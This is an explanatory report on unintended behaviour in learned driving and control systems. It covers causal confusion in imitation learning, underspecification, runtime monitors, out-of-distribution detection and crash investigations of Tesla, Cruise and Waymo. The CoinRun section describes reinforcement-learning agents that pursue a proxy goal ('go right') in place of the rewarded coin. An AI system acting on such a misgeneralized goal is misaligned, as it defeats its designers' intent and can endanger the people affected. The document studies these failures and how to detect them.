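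Researchers tested how seeing the previous action affects imitation learning on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. For each task, they trained one imitator on the normal observations and another on observations that also included the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the imitators made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the imitators trained on normal observations approached the expert's performance, while those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator that could see the previous action had the lower error on held-out data but played worse.

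De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove about half as far and needed an average of 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30. It also had more collisions, although the spreads around those averages overlap. Removing the record of recent motion is a crude fix, because that information is useful to a driver.

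Their own remedy is to search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. With *n* features in an observation, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is over a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They train one network with random subsets of the features hidden, so it can act on any subset. Then they intervene, either by letting the network act on different subsets and recording the total reward, or by asking the expert what to do where the network's actions differ most between subsets. To avoid trying every subset, they estimate a separate weight for each feature.

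On the two control tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked on these tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one of them to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, only running the policies helped. The method depends on having separate features to hide, and performance fell when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the features of one task together. They hadn't tried the method on realistic driving, where running every candidate policy would include running the one that never brakes.

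Later methods have weaker requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings, but it assumes that the misleading signal is the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate the method on two small control tasks.

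Each of these remedies adds something the recordings lack, such as rewards, an expert's answers, control over the starting state or prior knowledge of which signal misleads. Waymo's reinforcement learning in simulation also adds missing information, since a simulated car that never braked would soon hit someone. But simulation can distinguish two rules only if they lead to different results in the simulated scenes.

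### Equal scores on ordinary tests

De Haan and colleagues studied one kind of misleading signal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem is general. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, although here the data are inadequate, not anyone's instructions.

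One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate per day and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 equally well. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, compared with about 4.5% for the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious will settle which pair is right, but counting early cases more carefully won't.

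D'Amour and colleagues predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them as a stand-in for the others. The researchers built 1,000 models with different stand-ins. The models scored about equally well on British participants, but their scores varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. A model's score on British participants was only weakly correlated with its score on the other participants (the rank correlation was 0.135).

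They then looked at neural networks for images, medical scans, language and health records. For one image test, they trained 50 copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, and all scored close to 75.9%. In all these areas, they found that models with matching scores could differ on *stress tests*, which check a particular behaviour using specially chosen inputs. A stress test can score subgroups separately, change the data in a known way, or change one feature of a single input to see whether the output changes. For a car, the last kind could mean replaying a street scene with the school-zone sign removed.

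Their results also suggest a way to tell two causes apart. If the data favour a wrong rule, as with the delayed brake light, identically trained models should all have the same defect. If the data fit several rules equally well, the models may learn different ones. The 12 driving imitators of Codevilla and colleagues, whose success in dense traffic varied so much with the random seed, might be an example of the second.

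Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because when more than one rule fits the training data, they can all learn the same wrong one if it is easier for that type of network to learn. This happened in an experiment with a video game.

### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. This happened across several random seeds.

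"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. This differs from a failure caused by a badly designed reward, because the reward here was correct. The coin still had some influence on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

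In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers meant "line" rather than "yellow", and the training reward was consistent with both. If the designers hadn't decided which they meant, the behaviour would also be a case of underspecified scope.

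The agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the agents kept using location as a guide until the target's position varied over quite a large area. Designers therefore can't assume that 2% is enough for another task.

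*CoinRun* (2023) claims a different solution, in which an agent kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. This could help once the changed situations have turned up, but a company couldn't use it to find out in advance which goal its system has learned.

### Wrong goals and poor generalisation

Langosco and colleagues class goal misgeneralization as one type of failure under distribution shift, but they claim it behaves differently from the other type, in which the agent loses its skill. They therefore accept part of a sceptic's possible objection that "wrong goal" adds nothing to "poor generalisation". On this view, the agent learned a rule that worked in training and failed in the test, as many other models have, and talk of goals only makes a program sound like a person.

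To make the difference exact, they ask how well two explanations account for a test run τ, the sequence of states and actions:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over fixed rules *d* that need not serve any goal

Here η is the weight that an observer gives each goal or rule beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test and *p*_agent is on average larger than *p*_device. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the target's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.067 for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments, and there is no obvious list of goals and weights for a car.

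The better argument for the distinction is that designers can use it to predict which data will fix the fault. The CoinRun levels already varied a lot in layout and hazards, which gave the agents robust skills but did not teach them to pursue the coin. A few levels with moved coins separated the coin from the right-hand wall, which more levels of the same kind would not have done. A designer who knew only that the agents generalised poorly would not know which kind of variety to add.

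The two cases should also produce different failures in a car. If a policy has learned to slow down for school-zone signs, it should drive smoothly but too fast past children on a street without signs, and slow down needlessly on an empty street with signs. A policy that handles school streets badly should make errors on both streets, perhaps braking late or steering poorly. In tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the model that followed the road printed on a wall showed something like the first pattern.

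Langosco and colleagues also argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes. That seems plausible for a system with many options, but at freeway speed a car that loses its skill can be just as deadly as one with the wrong goal.

The sceptic's objection is partly right, because a test may not determine the goal either. CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level could have been heading right or heading for the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agents passed through it in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so even within one agent there was no single learned goal. It is safer to treat a "goal" as a short description that predicts behaviour over a stated range of tests. Such a description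 adds little in the case of the brake-light car, which has simply lost the ability to stop.

### Driving models that take instructions

Some recent driving systems, known as vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction and produce a path for the car. As in CoinRun, their training data can fit more than one rule. If every recorded scene comes with one path and a sentence describing that path, and the scene alone is enough to predict the path, a model can fit the data without using the sentence.

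*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this with pairs of instructions. Both runs in a pair start from the same scene with the same simulator seed, but one instruction might be to turn left and the other to go straight on. The two instructions are mutually exclusive, but both are possible, since a program with privileged information had completed each one. Software checks whether the car did everything the instruction required, safely and in time, without meeting the criterion for the other instruction. The test has 64 pairs in the CARLA simulator, each in three wordings, and 30 pairs in reconstructions of real streets. The table gives the strict success rates of the main systems.

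| Model | CARLA, single instructions | CARLA, both in a pair | Real streets, single instructions | Real streets, both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 11.67% | 0% |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 6.67% | 3.33% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OneVL | 0.52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
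| Alpamayo2-Super | Not tested | Not tested | 13.33% | 0% |
| AutoVLA | Not tested | Not tested | 1.67% | 0% |
| ReCogDrive | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary driving scores showed little sign of this. On the reconstructed streets, Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road, and it covered an average of 97% of its reference paths.

You et al. stress that 93.2% of the successful CARLA runs had no successful partner. On its own, this figure doesn't show that the models ignored their instructions. If each model had completed instructions at random, at its own overall rate, about 91% of the successes would still have had no successful partner. This comparison is rough, because an easy scene should help with both instructions and produce more pairs. But with success rates this low, it is hard to tell whether the models ignored their instructions or just rarely succeeded.

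The single-instruction rates suggest that the models lacked skill. A competent driver that ignored instructions, but always did the same one of the two things requested in a pair, would complete 50% of single instructions and no pairs. No model came close to 50%. When Alpamayo 1.5 was asked to park in one of two named spaces, it drove more than 160 metres each time and parked in neither. No model succeeded in any of the 504 runs that required an ordered visit, a conditional choice or a return to a remembered place. SimLingo turned left under all three wordings of one request, but two of those runs failed on safety.

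The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in a simpler test on recordings from Waymo's cars. The models only had to predict a path for the next five seconds, and the instructions concerned speed or whether to stop. Four models completed between 34% and 38% of single instructions. If success on one instruction had been independent of success on the other, they would have completed both instructions in 12% to 15% of pairs, but the best model did so in 1.24% and the other three in none. In a larger set of recordings, changing the instruction moved the predicted path by an average of only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, while the reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 metres apart. The models seem to have barely responded to the instructions, which a lack of parking skill can't explain.

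Individual cases also show skilled driving towards the wrong goal. Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a slow truck after being told to stay behind it. But in another scene it passed or followed a slow vehicle as instructed, so it had at least some ability to do both.

Lack of skill probably explains most of the low scores on the longer tasks, and weak use of language most of those on the short predictions. You et al. consider training with one path per scene a plausible reason for the weak use of language, but they haven't tested it. SimLingo's training already includes alternative instructions for the same scene, which should favor following the instruction over predicting the path from the scene alone. SimLingo was the only model to complete a pair on the reconstructed streets, but one pair out of 30 is too few to credit the training method, and Alpamayo 1.5 did equally well in CARLA.

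Completing a pair doesn't prove that a model used the instruction either. A model that ignored the instruction and chose at random between two manoeuvres it could perform would complete up to 25% of pairs by luck. Repeating the runs with the instruction removed or swapped would show whether it affected the choice. To test skill separately, researchers could give the model's controller a correct plan and see whether the car carries it out.

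## Detecting the limits of scope while driving

Some faults in a policy will remain after training, and some streets will contain things that nobody listed in the ODD. A car therefore needs a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks while driving whether the car is still within its scope or competence. The fallback manoeuvre in ISO 34503 depends on such a monitor.

### How a runtime monitor works

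The monitor first checks the conditions that the car can measure. It compares the car's position with a map of the approved area, the time with the approved hours, and the rain and temperature readings with their limits. If the ODD allows 10 mm of rain an hour and the sensor measures 14, the car is outside the ODD.

The car has to infer some conditions from imperfect evidence. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) describes a monitor that compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on a detailed map. A mismatch may mean that the car is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle, or only that the detector made an error. The monitor therefore uses a Bayesian network, a model of how events change one another's probability, which includes information about failures from earlier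 testing. For illustration, if 2% of the route is outside the ODD, and mismatches occur 80% of the time there and 5% of the time elsewhere, one mismatch raises the probability that the car is outside the ODD from 2% to about 25%. A second, independent mismatch raises it to 84%.

The monitor also checks the car's own parts, since mud on a lens or a weak brake can shrink the range of conditions the car can handle. Mut, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, give the example of a car whose brakes can supply 3 kilonewtons of force when its ODD requires at most 2. If a fault leaves 2.3 kilonewtons, the car can still cover its whole ODD. If only 1.5 remain, it must restrict itself, for instance by driving more slowly. Stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration, so a car with half its braking force must drive at about 71% of its former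 speed to stop in the same distance.

Next, the monitor calculates a score that estimates how closely the current input resembles the training data. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that the engineers chose.

Finally, the car has to respond. It can slow down to give itself more time, ask a remote assistant for advice, or stop. Slowing down is usually the least disruptive option if the alarm turns out to be false.

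### Outside the ODD, unfamiliar, or wrong

The monitor's checks test for different things. A car can be outside its ODD and still drive correctly, and it can misread a scene that its developers have recorded hundreds of times. The table gives four examples.

| Situation | Outside the ODD? | Unfamiliar input? | Model likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary dry street one block beyond the approved area | Yes | No | No |
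| Low sun on a street the company has often recorded | No | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, whom the car still avoids | No | Yes | No |
| A mural that the detector labels as a bus | No | Yes | Yes |

A monitor that checks only the map would raise an alarm in the first case and miss the other three. One that checks only for unfamiliar inputs would miss the low sun and might stop the car for the dinosaur. Developers sometimes use unfamiliarity as a proxy for error because they can measure it without knowing the right answer, and the two often occur together.

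### Why a model's own confidence is weak evidence

It might seem simpler to ask the model how sure it is. A typical classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class it knows and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), summed over all classes *j*.

Suppose the raw scores for an object are 6 for "pedestrian", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "bicycle". Softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99.1%. If every score is ten points lower, at −4, −9 and −10, the probability is still 99.1%, although the low scores may mean that the object resembles none of the classes. Softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes, even if the object is a kangaroo.

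Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a more general result in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. In ReLU networks, a very common type, scaling up the values of almost any input far enough pushes confidence toward 100%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to street images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but it shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs become stranger.

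*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) distinguishes uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by too little training data. Most methods that read uncertainty directly from a network's output capture the first kind. With these methods, a blurred shape halfway between a dog and a child may get a suitably low confidence, while an object from outside the training data gets a high one.

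Good average results can hide a detector's overconfidence on unfamiliar images. Suppose a detector reports 95% confidence on each of 10,000 images. It is right on 95% of the 9,900 familiar ones but only 40% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.45%, so its confidence seems accurate to within about half a percentage point.

Confidence is even less useful when the detector misses an object altogether. A detector normally reports confidence only for the objects it finds, so a missed truck gets no score, and the planner receives the same output as it would if the road were empty.

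### Ensembles, distances and cross-checks

Alternatively, engineers can train several networks on the same task with different random seeds and measure how much their outputs differ. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a shape is a person. If all four output 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If two output 0.99 and two output 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each estimate is nearly certain, and the training data evidently did not determine the answer. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by subtracting the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty in bits) of the networks' outputs from the entropy of their average output. The difference is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.92 in the second.

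An ensemble of four networks needs about four times as much computing power as one network. Another method, dropout, needs less computing power and runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Sicking and colleagues explain that both methods approximate the uncertainty due to missing training data. Neither method helps when every network has learned the same wrong rule.

Another method measures distance in *feature space*. Before a network produces its answer, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, or features, *f*. Engineers record the average features *μ* of the training images and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance *d* of a new image is given by

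*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. If the features vary independently, a feature that is off by 5 adds 25 to *d*² when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when its standard deviation is 10. This method can fail because the network learned its features for other purposes. If it gives a mural much the same features as a bus, the mural will lie close to real buses and the monitor will not flag it.

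A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. Having the extra sensor is not enough, since the model with lidar still drove into a printed wall. A separate check that stops the car when lidar detects a large obstacle, regardless of the camera network's output, might have prevented the crash.

Comparing sensors is most useful when they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same one 0.01% of the time. If thick fog makes both miss the same 0.5% of obstacles, the joint rate is at least fifty times as high. A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for steam and exhaust fumes.

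### Missed detections and false alarms

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) compared several of these methods in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a test on street photographs that contain unusual objects such as animals and strange vehicles. Each method scored every pixel by how unfamiliar it looked. The researchers set each method's threshold so that it missed only 5% of the pixels on unusual objects, then counted how many ordinary pixels it flagged by mistake.

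| Method | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 5% | About 72% |
| Dropout | 5% | About 70% |
| Distance in feature space | 5% | About 87% |
| Ensemble | 5% | About 91% |
| Network also trained to be unsure about unrelated objects | 5% | About 15% |

Flagging 95% of pixels at random would also miss 5% and would give a false-alarm rate of 95%. The ensemble and the distance measure barely improved on this, and both did worse than the network's own confidence, so good reasons for distrusting confidence don't guarantee that the alternatives will work. The last method did much better because its training included examples of things it should not recognise. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) brought the false-alarm rate on the same test down to about 5% with a newer kind of network and similar extra training.

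These rates are for pixels in selected photographs, so they don't predict how often a car would stop unnecessarily. But even a 5% rate would be high if it applied to whole scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor misses 5% of unfamiliar scenes and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, then in 10,000 scenes it would raise about one correct alarm and 500 false ones.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the car respond only when the detector flags several frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three flagged frames would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%, but it would also cut the detection rate from 95% to 86%. In practice, the same odd shadow can trigger the detector in every frame until the car has passed it, so false alarms fall by less. Waiting for more frames also delays the car's response.

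### What a monitor cannot learn

Some errors are unavoidable. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of observation *x* among familiar situations and *q*(*x*) its probability among unfamiliar ones. If the monitor flags *x*, it adds *p*(*x*) to its false-alarm rate. If it doesn't, it adds *q*(*x*) to its missed-detection rate. Either way it adds at least the smaller of the two, so for every possible monitor

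false alarms + missed detections ≥ Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)).

If this overlap is 0.2, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate must miss at least 15% of unfamiliar situations. Better training can't lower that minimum, but an extra sensor might, because it can reveal differences between situations that used to look alike.

The developer also doesn't know *q*, since it describes situations that nobody has recorded. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that in several broad settings, no learning method can guarantee near-optimal detection for every kind of unfamiliar input. It also identifies narrower settings in which a guarantee is possible, such as when the possible inputs are suitably limited.

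City streets don't obviously fit those settings. Sicking and colleagues point out that image networks often have around a million input dimensions and very sparse training data, so one can hardly tell which new inputs lie between the training examples and which lie beyond them. A developer can train the monitor on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, as the best method in the table did, and this should help to the extent that the real ones resemble the stand-ins.

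### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer work properly and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. In some, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

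An alert that depends on losing sight of another vehicle can easily come too late. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second. If the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 118 metres to stop. If dust limits visibility to 60 metres, the driver cannot stop in time for a stationary truck, however quickly the system reports it. The monitor has to react to the dust itself, and the car has to slow to about 40 mph before an obstacle comes into view.

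Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA is concerned that the updated monitor also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a missed-detection rate, because that would also require knowing how often the monitor warned drivers in time under such conditions.

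NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it on March 18, 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is looking at six more incidents. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the moment the system disengages. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to submit eight of its answers. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

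Even a timely alert helps only if the driver can respond. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

### The Cruise crash and the minimal risk condition

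A car with nobody at the wheel can't hand over to a driver, so when it can't continue its trip, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, pulling over to the kerb or leaving the road. The safest choice depends on where the car is and what has just happened. Stopping in the lane may be right on a quiet street but very dangerous on a railway crossing or just beyond the crest of a hill.

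The fallback therefore has its own scope. Somebody has to decide which kind of stop suits each situation, and the car has to recognise the situation it is in, perhaps using the same sensors and software that just failed.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and General Motors and published its *Report to the Boards of Directors* in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

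Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but had wrongly classified it as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact. This makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. But the car carried out this response in a situation it was not designed for.

The perception error started this sequence, but the fallback rule also let the car move when it had lost track of a person it had just hit. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out more. A specification could likewise require the car to stay where it is after a possible collision with a person until someone has established where that person is. Cruise moved towards this in November 2023, when it recalled 950 vehicles and changed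 their software to keep them stationary after such a crash.

A car that stays stopped can cause problems too. It may block an ambulance, and someone has to decide when it can move again. If nobody is inside, that person will often be a remote assistant.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. A caption in the article described one car as unable to detect traffic lights, which might suggest that the cars couldn't handle a dark signal.

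Waymo gives a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is the safest. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion. On this account, the cars had a suitable rule, but some were delayed while they waited for confirmation that they should apply it.

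Waymo says the delays contributed to congestion on streets that the failed signals had already overwhelmed. The count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how well the cars coped, because it may include cars that waited ten minutes to cross.

The backlog shows that remote assistance depends on cars needing help at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten cars need help at once. More than 20 need help less than 0.2% of the time, so 20 assistants are nearly always enough. If a power cut raises the share of cars needing help to 10%, about 100 cars need help and 80 have to wait. The waiting cars block the traffic behind them, which may include more cars that need help.

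Images from that day also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants treat each car as a separate case. Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported.

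Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in deployment, when it had fewer cars, and is now adapting them to its larger fleet, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. An update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks on the car's judgement. How much is lost depends on how good those checks are, and they can be wrong. In Austin, a car was correctly waiting for children when an assistant gave it a wrong answer about a school bus, and it drove past them.

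The update also deals with only one kind of emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. An earthquake could at once put out traffic lights, damage roads and cut the cars' data links to remote assistants, and adding staff would not help cars that can't reach them.

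### UN rules on leaving the ODD

In June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Documents on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, show that the working groups were still changing the fallback requirements in Regulation No. 185 shortly before its adoption.

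A separate guidance document on applying the rules includes a passage on systems operating outside their ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a compromise on that passage, which replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording fits a car that has left its ODD because of fog, without breaking any rule. The passage also now refers to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", and the guidance defines an ODD as the conditions for which developers designed one feature. A car with separate features for freeways and city streets could therefore leave the ODD of one while still inside the ODD of the other, so its monitor would have to track which feature was driving.

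According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table in drafts of the rules. The newer term is more modest and fits the Cruise case better, because the car was trying to reduce its risk when it pulled over, but few people would call the resulting risk minimal.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA workshops on ADS status report*, the working group expected the guidance to be formally adopted in November 2026, but agreed to offer no guidance on how to report cases in which a system needed remote interaction to get through a driving situation. One company might therefore report every confirmation request at a dark traffic light, while another reports only the cars that could not move without help.

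## Finding unintended behaviour across a fleet

A runtime monitor must assess each scene within seconds, and it will miss some situations it should have flagged. A company can find some of these later through *field monitoring*, the collection and review of events from all deployed vehicles. One car driving past a stopped school bus may look like an isolated error, but a dozen cars doing so within two months suggest a fault in their shared software. The company can detect that pattern only if it records the right events and knows how many to expect.

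### What crash counts miss

Crashes are the obvious events to count, and counting them is sometimes enough to find unintended behaviour. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after identifying 16 crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes or merge without yielding. The fault caused minor crashes often enough to show a pattern even in a small fleet.

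Even one crash can reveal a fault if investigators work out how it happened. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The sequence suggests the car did not retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view.

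Many unintended actions cause no crash, so a company that counted only crashes would miss them. Waymo reported no collisions from its cars passing stopped school buses, which outsiders noticed through a television station's video and a school district's cameras (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). According to AutoSpies, Waymo also told NHTSA of 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026, and said that none had caused a collision or injury.

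Behaviour that could kill someone may not do so for a long time. Suppose that once a week a fault makes a car in the fleet drive past a stopped school bus, and that one in 1,000 of these passes hits a child. The first collision would then happen after about 19 years, on average.

### Leading indicators

Crash and injury counts are *lagging indicators*, because they measure harm that has already happened. *Leading indicators* measure events that tend to come before harm. These events are usually far more frequent, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. The table gives four common leading indicators, with examples of faults each could reveal or miss.

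| Indicator | Could reveal | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | Driving past a school bus's stop arm | Driving at a legal speed that is too fast for a crowded school street |
| Near misses | Braking late for pedestrians | Entering a closed lane with nobody in it |
| Hard braking | Braking for debris that does not exist | Failing to brake at all |
| Requests for help | Hesitating at dark traffic lights | Confidently mistaking a mural for a bus |

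All four also depend on what the car recorded. If its software did not recognise the flashing lights on a bus, passing the bus may look legal in the log. A company can partly correct for this by reanalysing the recordings with a larger model, which can also use frames from after the car acted. Police reports, complaints and other people's cameras also help because they don't rely on the car's perception.

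Near misses need a numerical definition. One common measure is time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Another measure, distance headway, is the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The European Commission tested measures of both kinds in October 2026 on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance headway scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5.

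Those scores are fairly good, but they come from crashes by human drivers, and software can fail in different ways. People often follow too closely, whereas a driverless car may keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and then turn into a construction zone. Time to collision would not flag most of Waymo's school-bus passes either, since a child standing beside the bus is not in the car's path.

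A leading indicator can also become unreliable if the company treats it as a target. Engineers can reduce the number of hard-braking events by helping the car anticipate better, or by making it brake less firmly when it needs to stop. The count falls either way, so they have to check it against other measures.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, links such measures to a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. The argument depends on claims and assumptions about the car and its surroundings, some of which may be false. In UL 4600, a *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, used to test one of these claims or assumptions. The European Commission uses the term more broadly, for any metric that tracks the safety of a driving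 system in operation.

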